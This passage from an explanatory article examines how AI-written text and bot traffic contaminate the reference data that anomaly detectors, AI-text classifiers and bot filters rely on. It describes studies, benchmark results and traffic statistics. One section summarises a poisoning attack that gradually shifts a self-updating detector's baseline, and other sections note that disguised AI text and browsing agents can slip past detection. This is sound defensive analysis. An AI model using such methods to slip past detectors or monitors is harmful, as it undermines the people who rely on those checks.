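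*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* reports how badly this can go. Its researchers trained 11 anomaly detectors on records of normal operation from a water-treatment testbed, then repeated the training after adding attack records equal to between 1% and 10% of the normal ones. They scored the results by F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct and equals 1 for a perfect detector. Adding just 1% of randomly chosen attack records ruined four of the five best detectors:

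| Detector | F1 with clean training data | F1 with 1% attack records |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | 0.881 | 0.440 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.876 | 0.398 |
| Angle-based detector | 0.874 | 0.305 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.848 | 0.335 |

The last three score an item by the training records closest to it, so a few attack records nearby can make a new attack look ordinary. Four detectors that summarise the data more coarsely lost at most 0.068. One of them, isolation forest, lost nothing, but it missed 42% of attacks even with clean training data. The most useful compromises were principal component analysis and a one-class support vector machine, which both started at about 0.81.

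The researchers set every threshold on clean, labelled data, so all of this damage came from the models. An operator who also set the threshold on contaminated data could get worse results. However, the researchers split most of the data at random, which can put nearly identical consecutive records into both the training and the test data. That may exaggerate the harm to detectors that rely on close neighbours.

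Contamination also differs from true convergence, in which people come to write like AI systems. For any detector, the detection rate minus the false alarm rate is at most TV(A, H), the total variation distance between AI and human text. If that distance fell to 0.2, no detector with a 1% false alarm rate could catch more than 21% of AI texts, even with perfectly clean reference data. If it fell to zero, no detector could rank AI texts above human ones better than chance.

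The two problems are hard to tell apart by looking at the reference data. In the example, 9% contamination and a human shift of 0.5 each reduce the distance between AI texts and the reference data from 0.87 to 0.79. A correct threshold brings detection back to 75% in the case of contamination, but the best available detection after the human shift is 57%.

### Estimating the contaminated share

An operator who knew ε could correct the threshold without cleaning the data. Rearranging the equation for α gives

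false alarm rate = (flagged share of reference − ε × detection rate) / (1 − ε).

The operator can measure the first term on the reference data and the detection rate on freshly generated AI text. In the example with 10% contamination, a threshold of 2.33 flags 8.4% of the reference texts and 75% of AI texts. From these figures, the formula correctly gives a false alarm rate of 1%.

The result is sensitive to small errors in the estimate of ε, though. An operator who believed ε was 9% would choose a threshold of 2.72 and catch only 61% of AI texts. One who believed it was 11% would choose 2.07 and wrongly flag 1.9% of human texts, almost twice the intended rate.

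The data alone don't determine ε because, as Blanchard and colleagues point out, the same mixture can be split in many ways. A reference sample of 90% human text and 10% AI text is identical to one of 85% human text and 15% output from a different AI system, if a third of that system's output is indistinguishable from human writing. They therefore define ε as the smallest share that could explain the data. *Nonparametric semi-supervised learning of class proportions* (2016) relies on a similar condition, that one component cannot itself be a mixture containing the other.

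With a clean human sample, it is possible to put a lower limit on the AI share. The worst a detector could do is to catch every AI text, so

ε ≥ (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (1 − false alarm rate).

This is the correction formula for web surveys with the detection rate set to 100%. For the .com pages in the Pew study, it gives at least 8.4% in 2026, if the false alarm rate has not risen since 2022. In the running example, a threshold of 2.33 gives a lower limit of 7.5%, while a looser threshold of 1 gives 9.7%, close to the true 10%. Loosening the threshold further eventually leaves so few unflagged texts that the estimate depends mostly on chance.

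Blanchard and colleagues also prove that no useful upper limit on the share of anomalies in a sample holds for every possible kind of anomaly. Some AI output might resemble human writing so closely that no sample of a given size would reveal it. An analyst can therefore show that a sample contains AI text, but never that it contains none.

An analyst who has a representative sample of the AI output in question can put an upper limit on ε, the AI share of the reference data. Rearranging the bound on detection shows that ε is at most the flagged share of the reference data divided by the detection rate. In the example, a threshold of 4 flags 1.59% of the reference texts and 15.9% of AI texts, so ε is at most 10%. It is hard to know whether the sample is representative, because the AI text on the web comes from many models and has been edited to unknown degrees.

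Menon and colleagues can estimate the contamination of two samples at once, without a clean sample of either class. They have to assume that some items certainly belong to one class and some to the other. For text, this would mean that only a person would write some passages and only an AI would write others. That is plausible, but nobody can check it from contaminated data.

Perini, Bürkner and Klami (2022), in *Estimating the Contamination Factor's Distribution in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, estimate the share of anomalies in a single unlabelled dataset. They run several anomaly detectors on it and cluster the items by their scores. They assume each cluster is either entirely normal or entirely anomalous, and estimate which clusters are anomalous. The result is a range of plausible shares with a probability for each. They acknowledge that the lack of labels forces them to make "relatively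 strong assumptions".

All of these methods have limited value for setting thresholds. The most reliable estimates need a clean, current human sample, and an operator with a large enough sample could set the threshold directly from it without estimating ε.

### Attempts at repair

Deleting the reference items that look most like AI output tends to set the threshold too low, so the detector flags too many people. Suppose the operator in the example knew that exactly 10% of the reference texts were AI output and deleted the highest-scoring 10%. Some of the deleted texts would be human, and the new threshold of 1.94 would wrongly flag 2.6% of people. Even when the sample is purely human, removing the top 1% and resetting the threshold on the rest doubles the false alarm rate from 1% to 2%.

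Bashari and colleagues propose a more careful version, in which people check the highest-scoring items and delete only the confirmed anomalies. With 1,000 reference texts in the example, 100 of them AI, checking the top 50 would find about 49 AI texts and raise the detection rate from 10% to 56%. Checking the top 100 would restore it to 75%, with false alarms at almost exactly 1%. This is a large improvement for a small amount of labour, but it requires people who can find out what each item really is. A bank can ask a customer about a suspicious payment, but it is much harder to find out who or what wrote an anonymous web page.

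Masakuna and colleagues try to clean the data automatically, without knowing ε. They briefly train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses items and then reconstructs them, and record how well it reconstructs each item over the first ten rounds of training. Reconstruction quality tends to fluctuate differently for anomalies than for normal items, so the method removes items with unusual fluctuations. Across ten datasets and eight kinds of detector, cleaning improved F1 by an average of 11.2%, but the gains were uneven. The F1 of the local outlier factor method rose from 0.16 to 0.70 on heart recordings, while that of an autoencoder detector stayed at 0.73 on internet-device traffic.

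The method starts to perform poorly when anomalies exceed about 23% of the data. It also removes some items from clean data, though in the tests it kept at least 90% of normal items. A threshold set on the remaining data depends heavily on which items were removed. In the worst case, the method would remove the highest-scoring tenth of human texts, and a threshold set to flag 1% of the rest would flag 10.9% of all human texts.

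Patra and Ben Taieb adjust a trained detector's scores without changing the data or the detector. They add a second score from an outside source, with a weight that sets how much to trust it. For images, the second score came from CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a written description, for example of a damaged cable. They tested the method with seven detectors on eight image datasets with 10% contamination.

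Combining a detector with CLIP sometimes helped a lot. On one set of product photographs, it raised the AUROC of the PatchCore detector from 27% to 63%. But CLIP alone scored 74% there, so the operator would have done better to discard the contaminated detector. In other cases the combination scored higher than either one alone. For example, a detector with 62% and CLIP with 60% reached 67% together. Weak outside evidence could also make a detector worse. One fell from 89% to 69%, though only to 73% with a variant that chose the weight automatically.

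With strong outside evidence, performance hardly changed as contamination rose from 5% to 15%. This would make sense if most of the information came from CLIP, which was not trained on the contaminated data. For AI text, the equivalent would be evidence from a source that AI output has not also contaminated.

### When AI output is the majority

All these repairs rely on anomalies being a minority, which they may not be. Even when a threshold set on clean data keeps the error rates fixed, a growing AI share changes how likely a result is to be correct. As the AI share of incoming texts rises from 1% to 50%, the chance that a text flagged by the example detector is AI rises from 43% to 99%, while the chance that an unflagged text is human falls from 99.7% to 80%. At an AI share of 90%, the chance that an unflagged text is human is 31%.

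This affects anyone who refills a rolling reference with texts that have passed the detector. When half of incoming texts are AI, one in five of the additions will be AI, and these will be the AI texts that the detector scores as most human.

Security researchers studied self-updating detectors long before chatbots, because attackers can exploit the updates. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) analyses a detector that keeps a running average of recent traffic and flags anything further than a fixed radius from it. The attacker repeatedly sends data that falls just inside the boundary, on the side nearest the attack they eventually want the detector to accept. Each item moves the average a little closer to that attack.

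The number of items this attack needs depends on the detector's memory. Earlier work had assumed that the detector keeps every item, so each new one moves the average less than the last. Starting from 1,000 items, an attacker would need about 19,000 more to move the average by three radii, and the number grows exponentially with distance. Kloft and Laskov showed that with a fixed-size memory the number grows only in proportion to distance. If the memory holds 1,000 items, 3,000 are enough. But a detector with unlimited memory also adapts very slowly to legitimate change, and the reason for updating a detector is to keep up with that change.

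They also proved that an attacker with a small, capped share of the traffic can move the average only a limited distance, and experiments on real web traffic supported their analysis. The distance is limited because honest traffic keeps pulling the average back. If the detector accepts all honest traffic and the attacker's share is ν, the average settles at a distance of about ν/(1 − ν) radii. This distance is 0.11 radii when the attacker sends a tenth of the traffic, one radius at half and three at three quarters. Growing AI traffic can shift a rolling baseline in the same way without anyone planning it, whether the baseline describes website visitors or the behaviour of AI agents. Undirected traffic would usually move the baseline less per item than a deliberate attack.

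## Detectors of AI-written text

The detectors that schools, publishers and researchers use on text mostly rely on human writing from before 2022 as their reference. The best of them rarely mislabel other human writing from that period as AI-generated. Nobody knows how often they mislabel what people write today, but a simulation with older texts suggests that the error rate rises as writing changes. Engineers can update detectors for new AI models by generating text with them, but they have no equally easy source of current human text.

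### Classifiers trained on matched pairs

Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, describe how their company built its detector. They began with about 28 million human-written documents from 2021 or earlier. For some of these, they had a language model write a counterpart, for example by asking it for a title that would suit an essay and then for an essay with that title. Because both texts cover the same topic, a classifier has to learn differences in style instead.

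A neural network learns from labelled texts by adjusting its internal weights until its scores separate the two classes. Emi and Spero found that their network soon stopped improving because most of the examples were too easy to teach it anything more. They therefore ran the partly trained network on the rest of the human documents, added those it wrongly flagged as AI to the training set along with new AI counterparts, and trained the network again. This procedure, called hard negative mining, concentrates training on the human writing that the detector is most likely to misclassify. They report 99% accuracy on 1,976 documents that they selected themselves.

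The early cut-off date keeps AI text out of the human class, but it also means the network was trained without any confirmed examples of how people write after years of using chatbots.

### Predictability to a language model

The other main approach measures how predictable a text is. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. The detector runs a finished text through such a model and records the probability of each token that the writer actually used. A common summary of these n probabilities is the perplexity:

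perplexity = exp(−(sum of the log-probabilities) / n)

Perplexity measures how improbable a text's tokens are under a language model. If every token had a probability of one in four, the perplexity would be 4, and at one in twenty it would be 20. Language models tend to pick more likely tokens than people do, so a low perplexity suggests AI. GPTZero, a commercial detector, combines perplexity with "burstiness", which is how much the tokens' predictability varies across a text.

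Some subjects are more predictable than others, whoever writes about them. Fast-DetectGPT, a research method, allows for this by working out what log-probability the model would expect if it had chosen each token itself:

score = (actual log-probability − expected log-probability) / standard deviation

A high score means that the writer chose likely tokens more consistently than the model's own random choices would have.

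Predictability methods don't need human text for training, but their operators need some to set the threshold. Emi and Spero point out that these methods mistake famous human documents, such as the Declaration of Independence, for AI text, because language models were trained on them and so predict them well. Plain vocabulary may also cause false alarms. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), an article on the mathematics of detection, recounts a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 12%. Emi and Spero report no false alarms on the 91 original essays.

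Detectors can also fail on newer models. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, ran Fast-DetectGPT on scientific abstracts, using small open models with at most seven billion parameters to compute the probabilities. It reliably detected abstracts by Llama 3.3, but its AUROC for GPT 5.5 was below 50%, meaning that it tended to rate the GPT 5.5 abstracts as more human than the human ones. Small models probably predict the text of much stronger models poorly.

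### Results on old human text

In 2026, Epoch AI, a research group, tested three commercial detectors on 495 passages of about 500 words each by 99 authors. The passages were blog posts, fiction and scientific writing, all written before ChatGPT. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 297 passages from simple prompts.

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) used 1,992 human passages from before 2020 in six genres, from novels to restaurant reviews. Four language models wrote a counterpart to each. The paper also tested RoBERTa, an open-source classifier trained on output from the much older GPT-2.

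| Detector | Epoch AI: human passages flagged | Epoch AI: AI passages missed | Jabarian and Imas: human passages flagged, by genre | Jabarian and Imas: AI passages missed, by genre and model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 0–0.8% | 0–2% |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 0–2.4% | 0–7% |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | 1 of 297 | 0–2.2% | 0–4.5% |
| RoBERTa | not tested | not tested | 31–78% | 0.5–51% |

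Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false alarms were on fiction. Detection rates fall, sometimes sharply, when someone deliberately disguises AI text.

The commercial products did very well, but 0 false alarms in 495 passages doesn't mean the true false alarm rate is zero. If the passages were independent, a true rate of up to about 0.6% would be compatible with this result. Epoch AI acknowledges that the passages came in groups of five per author, so the real uncertainty is larger.

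To show each detector at its best, Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold for each genre that worked best on the texts they were testing. Pangram's thresholds ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1 for novels. An operator without labelled texts of the right genre couldn't find these thresholds. Jabarian and Imas also set thresholds in the more usual way, from a chosen limit on false alarms. Only Pangram could meet a limit of 0.5% and still detect AI text well.

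*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low false alarm rates for Pangram and GPTZero on essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT's release, but only when counting the detectors' plain "AI" verdicts. When the researchers also counted "mixed" verdicts and GPTZero's lower-confidence verdicts, GPTZero's false alarm rate rose about tenfold.

### False alarms on people writing now

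Like the error checks behind the web surveys, these tests use only old human writing, so they can't show how often the detectors wrongly flag people writing now. They may even overstate the detectors' accuracy on old text. Epoch AI chose well-known authors whose work was freely available online before 2022, and detector companies gather much of their training text from the same kind of source. Jabarian and Imas say they don't expect their own results to last, and recommend regular public audits.

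Running a detector on recent text doesn't show how often it wrongly flags human writing. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports that Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 306 published abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Of 336 abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%. The researchers decline to call these false alarms, since some of the abstracts' authors probably used AI.

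The differences between subjects are hard to explain. Pangram flagged 21 of 79 recent abstracts in theology, but only 8 of 83 in computer science and 2 of 95 in chemistry. Theologians may use AI more than computer scientists do, which would be surprising, or their unaided prose may have moved closer to a chatbot's. Pangram also flags AI text less often in the sciences. When Gemini 3 Flash reworded recent abstracts, Pangram flagged 92% in theology and 70% in computer science, but that difference is too small to account for the gap between the originals. The gap also can't be because theological prose has always resembled AI output, since Pangram flagged no theology abstracts from the earlier period.

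*Style as a Confound* (2026) found a similar rise in academic writing by non-native speakers, and suggests that highly polished language has become more common since ChatGPT. One of its detectors, a version of RoBERTa, went from flagging 92.7% of original texts to 96.4%. However, this detector flags nearly everything, so it is poorly suited to measuring change.

### A simulated decade of drift

Ren and colleagues worked around the lack of confirmed recent human text by supposing that people had started using language models widely just after 2010. Under that assumption, a detector's designer could trust only human writing from 2010 or earlier. They then tested such a detector on abstracts from each even-numbered year up to 2020. People had in fact written those abstracts, so every flag was a false alarm.

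The abstracts came from arXiv, a preprint server. Four language models produced the AI versions by summarising each abstract, writing a new one from the summary and checking the grammar. The researchers trained a small neural network on 2,500 human and 2,500 AI abstracts from 2010, and used it to classify single sentences.

The network mistook 14.1% of human sentences from 2010 for AI text, and 26.6% of those from 2020, while its scores for AI sentences hardly changed. The increase is more important than the false alarm rates themselves, which are far higher than those of commercial products, partly because a single sentence contains little evidence.

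The researchers also tested a widely used method, published by Liang and colleagues in 2024, that uses word frequencies to estimate the share of AI text in a whole collection. When they calibrated it on 2010 data and gave it only human sentences, its estimate of the AI share rose from 2.3% for 2010 to 15.1% for 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released.

Some of this drift may have little to do with style. Between 2010 and 2016, the average human sentence in the sample grew from 22.9 to 23.6 words, slightly closer to the AI sentences, at 24 to 31 words. The mix of subjects on arXiv also changed over the decade as computer science grew, so a detector limited to one field might have drifted less. But nobody in the simulation was learning to write from chatbots. Since 2022 people have been picking up some chatbot vocabulary, which moves human writing directly towards the text the detector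 is looking for.

The problem may already affect published estimates of AI use. Ren and colleagues trained detectors on data from 2020 and applied them to abstracts from 2023 and 2025. Their ordinary classifiers estimated an increase in AI use more than three times as large as that estimated by a method designed to resist drift. The true figure is unknown, but Pangram's estimate was close to the lower one, which suggests that a large, professionally trained classifier has so far remained reliable despite several years of drift.

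### New models and retraining

When AI writing changes, detectors catch less of it. Nakajima and Mizuno's classifiers failed on a new generation of models, and Ren and colleagues found the same problem in Pangram, a commercial detector. After OpenAI released GPT 5.4 in March 2026, Ren and colleagues had it rewrite 100 abstracts from 2010. Pangram labelled 34% of the rewrites as AI-written or AI-assisted and the rest as human, although it was nearly perfect on older models. An updated version of Pangram, released in May, did much better on GPT 5.4.

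Pangram reported catching 99.5% of GPT 5.4's output around the time of the first test. Ren and colleagues can't fully explain the difference, but suggest that text length or their choice of prompt and subject may have caused it. A hundred abstracts in one genre are a small sample, so 34% is not a reliable estimate of Pangram's general detection rate at the time.

The recovery took about two months and required only labelled output from the new model, which anyone can generate in any quantity. Human drift has no remedy this simple. Ren and colleagues say they asked prominent companies in the field about it and know of no solution except paying people to write under conditions that rule out AI.

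### Learning from the incoming batch

Ren and colleagues propose to reduce the need for labelled text by using the texts that arrive for checking. An ordinary detector judges each text alone, but people who use AI rely on a small number of models, which produce similar text for everyone. They mention two professors who asked students to admit using AI and received many replies containing "sincerely apologize". One such reply would not have been evidence of AI use, but together the replies suggested that students had used AI to write the apologies.

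The method is a form of positive-unlabelled learning. In its simplest version, the program has a set of texts known to be human-written and an unlabelled batch that mixes human and AI texts. It looks for a classifier that labels every known human text as human, and as few of the unlabelled texts as possible.

Suppose the batch contains 400 human and 600 AI texts. If its human texts resemble the known ones, a classifier that accepts all the known texts will also accept those 400. It can reduce the total it accepts only by rejecting AI texts, and it reaches the minimum of 400 when it rejects all 600. In general, if λ is the human share of the batch,

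share of batch accepted = λ + (1 − λ) × share of AI texts accepted.

The program doesn't need the value of λ. Since λ is fixed, minimising the left side also minimises the share of AI texts accepted. The proof assumes that some classifier can separate human from AI text perfectly.

In practice, the researchers alternated between estimating λ and training the classifier. They assumed that the texts with the most human-looking scores were all human. If 20% of the known human texts score above a high cut-off but only 8% of the batch does, the human share of the batch is about 8/20, or 40%. The program sets aside the 40% of the batch that looks most human, treats the rest as AI text, and trains the classifier to separate it from the known human texts. It then repeats both steps with the improved classifier.

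An ordinary classifier trained on output from Llama 3.3 caught only 55% of sentences from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Classifiers that also learned from an unlabelled batch containing text from gpt-oss-120b did about as well as, or better than, classifiers trained on labelled examples of it.

To handle drift in human writing, the researchers swapped the roles of the two classes. They had AI models rewrite abstracts from the year under test, used the results as the known class, and used the program to identify the human sentences in the batch. Recognition of human sentences stayed almost level, at 90.2% for 2010 and 89.8% for 2020. A variant that also trained on labelled human text from 2010 fell from 91.1% to 85.9%, so the outdated examples seem to have brought back some of the drift. However, the version without them was worse than an ordinary classifier at catching AI text,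 and the researchers suspect that a good detector needs some labelled human writing.

Each version of the method handles change in one class by assuming that the other has stayed the same. If the known texts are old human writing, current human writing may look different enough for the program to class it as AI. For example, on a second benchmark, where the known human texts were scientific abstracts and the texts to judge were news, the adapted classifier wrongly flagged 86% of human news articles, hardly better than the ordinary classifier's 87%. If the known texts are AI output instead, text from an unfamiliar model may pass as human. Ren and colleagues did not test what happens when human and AI writing both change, as is happening now.

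The batches also suited the method, because AI text made up at least half of the unlabelled sentences in the main experiments and gave the program a large cluster to find. The researchers report that fairly small amounts of new AI text were enough in a separate test, but those batches still held thousands of sentences. A teacher with thirty essays could not use the method in the same way. Human writing can also be uniform, and lab reports that follow one template might form their own cluster.

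No version can survive full convergence between human and AI writing. Ren and colleagues prove that, for any classifier,

balanced accuracy ≤ (1 + TV) / 2

where TV is the total variation distance between human and AI text. This restates the earlier limit on any detector in terms of balanced accuracy.

The bound also means that a detector's accuracy sets a minimum distance between human and AI text. With training data from the right model, their classifiers usually had a balanced accuracy above 89% on single sentences, which implies a distance of at least 0.78. The human sentences in that experiment came from 2020, so the result shows that recent models still write differently from people in 2020 but doesn't measure how far they are from people in 2026.

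### AI text as the compact class

Zeng and colleagues also rely on the similarity of AI texts to one another, modelling AI output as a tight cluster and labelling anything far from it as human. On a collection covering 27 language models and ten subject areas, their main version reached an AUROC of 98.3%, compared with 89.0% for an ordinary classifier in the same study. At a true positive rate of 95%, its false positive rate was 8.9%, compared with 75.8% for the ordinary classifier.

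The method's advantage was largest on unfamiliar subjects, where it scored 97.9% and DeTeCtive, an earlier detector, scored 76.5%. On unfamiliar AI models the scores were 93.4% and 84.3%. This pattern fits the theory, in which a new kind of human writing is still far from the AI cluster but text from a new model may fall outside it. The comparisons with other detectors are somewhat uncertain, because the paper gives two AUROCs for Fast-DetectGPT on the same dataset, 60.3% in a table and 78.3% in the text.

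The approach would help with human drift only if people's writing did not move towards the cluster, as it would if they adopted a chatbot's phrasing. The method also still needs human text, both for a training step that pushes human and AI examples apart and for an operator to measure the false alarm rate at any threshold.

It is also unclear how tightly AI text clusters. Ren and colleagues found that the outputs of different models formed partly separate clusters, and that a detector trained on one model often missed text from another. Detectors worked better across models from the same family, such as Google's Gemini. An engineer might therefore have to maintain a set of clusters and add to it with each new model release, though this is still much easier than collecting current human text.

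### AI-polished text

The texts discussed so far were each written entirely by a human or entirely by an AI, but many people now write a draft and ask an AI to improve it. In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) took 300 human texts from before the widespread use of language models and had five models polish them to different degrees, from "extremely minor" to "major". They then tested twelve detectors on the roughly 14,700 resulting texts.

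Light AI polishing was often enough to get a text flagged as AI-written. GLTR, which judges text by how predictable its words are, flagged 7% of the unedited texts but 41% of those with extremely minor edits by GPT-4o. After extremely minor edits by Llama 2, an older and smaller model, ZeroGPT flagged 32% of texts, Pangram 43% and GPTZero 65%.

The amount of editing made little difference to how often detectors flagged a text. One version of RoBERTa flagged 48% of texts with minor polishing and 52% of those with major polishing. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 10.1% of texts when the researchers had asked for changes to 1% of the words, and 9.6% when they had asked for 75%.

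The researchers conclude that detectors penalise people who use older models. Another explanation is that Llama 2 changed the texts more than they had asked it to. They discarded any polished text whose meaning strayed too far from the original. In the part of the experiment with named degrees of polishing, this removed 38% of Llama 2's results but only 4% of GPT-4o's. Llama 2 may therefore have largely rewritten some of the texts that were flagged after "minor" edits.

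*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* tested a newer model on heavier edits by having Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of published abstracts and make it sound more human. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and 80% of those from 2023 to 2025. It had already flagged 15% of the recent abstracts before editing, but this doesn't fully explain the gap. If all of those had stayed flagged and the others had been flagged at the same rate as the older abstracts, the total would have been about 70%. The rest of the gap could come from AI use that Pangram missed in the originals, or from people now writing in a way that takes less editing to look like AI text.

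Jabarian and Imas suggest that schools could tolerate light AI help by setting a strict limit on false alarms, but that may not be enough. In the same test on abstracts, raising Pangram's threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 lowered the share of recent edited texts it flagged only from 85% to 80%.

Several newer detectors try to measure the amount of AI editing instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. EditLens scores each text on a scale with three zones for human, edited and AI-generated text. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) argues that AI editing leaves no uniform trace in general measures of style, though it does leave traces in particular words. "Notably" was 27 times as common in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" was 21 times as common.

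*MixDetect* (2026) estimates word by word how much of a text an AI edited and how heavily. Its overall score rose after AI editing in 99.5% of the pairs tested, and had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with the number of words changed. But those tests compared versions of a text before and after editing, and a teacher usually has only the final version. To interpret its score, the teacher needs to know what scores unedited writing gets, which requires current human text.

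### No agreed definition of AI-generated text

Whether a detector is wrong to flag AI-polished text depends on what it is supposed to find. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, show that researchers use very different definitions. One survey includes any text that a machine "produced, modified, or extended", which would cover an essay after an AI grammar check. Others mean text that a language model generated. Geng and Poibeau argue that detectors are in practice trained to find an even narrower category, the output that models give to common, direct prompts.

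A detector's score can be just as unclear. *Who Wrote This?* gives the example of a student's essay scored as "98% AI-generated", which might mean the probability that an AI wrote the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some stage, or the share of the text that resembles AI output. The article also distinguishes between judging how machine-like a text is, working out how it was produced, and proving who wrote it and in what circumstances. A good answer to one of these questions may not answer the others well.

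Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, measured how much the definition of AI text matters. They had 99 people write 362 texts in an editor that recorded every keystroke, prompt and AI suggestion, so they knew the origin of each word. About three quarters of the texts combined human and AI writing. On average, AI had produced half the words, and the text switched between human and AI writing 23 times.

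They then labelled the same texts according to several definitions. When they counted a document as AI-generated if AI had written at least half of it, Pangram's F1 was 0.93 and GPTZero's was 0.91. They also labelled each sentence by a rule that many universities might prefer, which allows AI to polish the language but forbids other uses. Under this rule, Pangram's F1 fell to 0.25 and it flagged 60% of the permitted sentences. The detector has no access to the prompt, so it can't directly distinguish a permitted correction from a forbidden contribution.

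Predictability methods also had a problem with their thresholds. One of them, Log Rank, ranked documents reasonably well, with an AUROC of 83%, but flagged 99% of those that were less than half AI-written. The researchers counted all of these as human, even if AI had written 40% of the text. Still, since Log Rank ranked documents this well, flagging almost all of them means its threshold was badly placed.

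Anyone who collects reference data faces the same choice of definition. An engineer assembling human essays from 2026 must decide whether to include those polished with AI. If they are left out, the detector would flag many people for using an AI grammar tool. Including them would raise the threshold for flagging text, so the detector would miss more text that an AI drafted and a person lightly revised.

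## Detectors of bots and browsing agents

Website operators have more evidence than a finished text for telling people from machines. They can examine the technical traces a visitor's software leaves and how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse. In three studies from 2026, combinations of these signals almost perfectly separated people from browsing agents, which are AI systems that operate a real web browser to carry out tasks for a user. But the largest human sample was 56 students, and none of the studies checked whether a trained detector still worked after the agents had changed.

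### Network, browser and behavioural signals

A website can learn a lot about a visitor before it sends a page. The visitor's internet address shows which network the request comes from, such as a home connection or a data centre. To set up an encrypted connection, the visitor's software sends a list of the encryption methods it supports. The contents and order of this list differ between programs and form a TLS fingerprint, named after the encryption protocol. Each request also carries headers, short lines that give details such as the browser's name and preferred languages.

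Once the page loads, a script on it can read the screen size, installed fonts, number of processor cores and many other details, which together form a browser fingerprint. The script can also record the time between key presses, the length of each scroll and the path of the mouse.

Some of these signals are known marks of automation. For example, some agents send headers that name a "headless" browser, which runs without a visible window. Cloudflare's *Bot scores* describes one engine that matches every request against a database of known malicious fingerprints, and another that uses a hidden script to detect headless browsers. Neither engine needs a model of human behaviour, though an operator would still need human traffic to measure how often the engines make mistakes.

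Behavioural signals usually do need such a model. A gap of five milliseconds between key presses is suspicious only because people type more slowly. Cloudflare's per-site anomaly detector relies on past traffic, and so does its main engine, a classifier that learns from traffic across the company's whole network.

That classifier needs examples of human visitors, and some of those examples may actually be bots. In one version of its documentation, Cloudflare says the engine estimates whether a visitor is human by predicting, for example, how likely the visitor is to solve a challenge, a test meant to stop bots. But browsing agents can solve some of these tests, as Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria point out in *FP-Agent* (2026), so passing one is weaker evidence of a person than it used to be. Frequent retraining helps the engine recognise new bots, but could also lead it to classify some agents as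 human. According to Cloudflare, customers who leave automatic updates off keep a fixed version of the model, which in effect freezes their reference for human visitors.

### What Cloudflare's 57.5% counts

On 3 June 2026, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that bots were making 57.5% of requests for web content (Tech Times, *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online*, 2026). The figure comes from a live chart on Cloudflare Radar, the company's public dashboard, and changes from day to day. The trade publication Affiverse quotes the chart's definition, which covers only requests for HTML, the files that contain the text and structure of web pages. Radar counts a request as a bot's if its bot score is below 30, according to Cloudflare's *Bot classes*. In the company's written report, *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear say only that more than half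 of traffic is now non-human.

Bots' share is much lower when all types of request are counted. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?*, which also uses Radar data, reports 33.2% for the second quarter of 2026 and 35.5% for the third. A likely reason is that a person's browser fetches images, scripts and other files along with each page, while many bots fetch only the page. Together, the two measures imply that people made about 2.7 times as many requests per page as bots did, although the periods don't match exactly.

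Neither figure is a share of visitors. If a fraction b of requests comes from bots, and the average bot makes k times as many requests as the average person, then

bot share of visitors = b / (b + k × (1 − b)).

With bots making 57.5% of requests, they would be 12% of visitors if each made 10 times as many requests as a human, and 1.3% if each made 100 times as many. The true ratio is unknown but could be large. Tech Times gives the example of a person who opens five tabs to compare cameras, while an agent doing the same job might request thousands of pages. Bots' share of accounts differs from their share of both requests and visitors, because many crawlers never log in and one operator can run thousands of accounts.

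It is also doubtful that browsing agents caused the crossover. Weiss and colleagues attribute it to agent traffic, but VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare's Web Page Traffic Data* reports that bots unrelated to AI were already making more page requests than people at the start of 2025. That year, Google's crawler made 4.5% of page requests and other AI bots made 4.2%, according to Cloudflare (2025). Many of the AI bots are crawlers too. Among crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare could identify, 52% of requests in June 2026 were for collecting AI training data.

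Other companies get different results. Fortune (2026) reports that Thales, a French security company, dates the crossover to 2023 and puts the bot share at 53% in 2026. Each company sees only its own customers' traffic. The figures also depend on detectors. On Cloudflare's chart, for example, an agent that scores 30 or more counts as a person.

Even so, the 57.5% figure matters for any detector that learns from unlabelled traffic, because a baseline of normal activity built from all of an average site's page requests would consist mostly of bot requests.

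### Automated visits on behalf of people

Site operators could once manage bots with a fairly stable list, letting in well-known crawlers, such as search engine crawlers, and blocking most other automation. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* that this no longer works, because an operator may want to block a crawler that collects training data but admit an agent that is booking a train ticket for a customer.

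Browsing agents also lack many of the older marks of automation. Many use Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google Chrome is based. Some run on the user's computer, so their requests come from the same home connection and browser as the user's. Others run in a company's data centre and are easier to recognise.

A site that recognises an agent still has to decide whether to let it in, because the same software could buy one concert ticket for a fan or hundreds for a reseller. Agents can declare themselves by signing their requests, but this is voluntary and many don't. Site operators who want to set rules for the rest have to rely on fingerprints and behaviour.

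### The FP-Agent experiment

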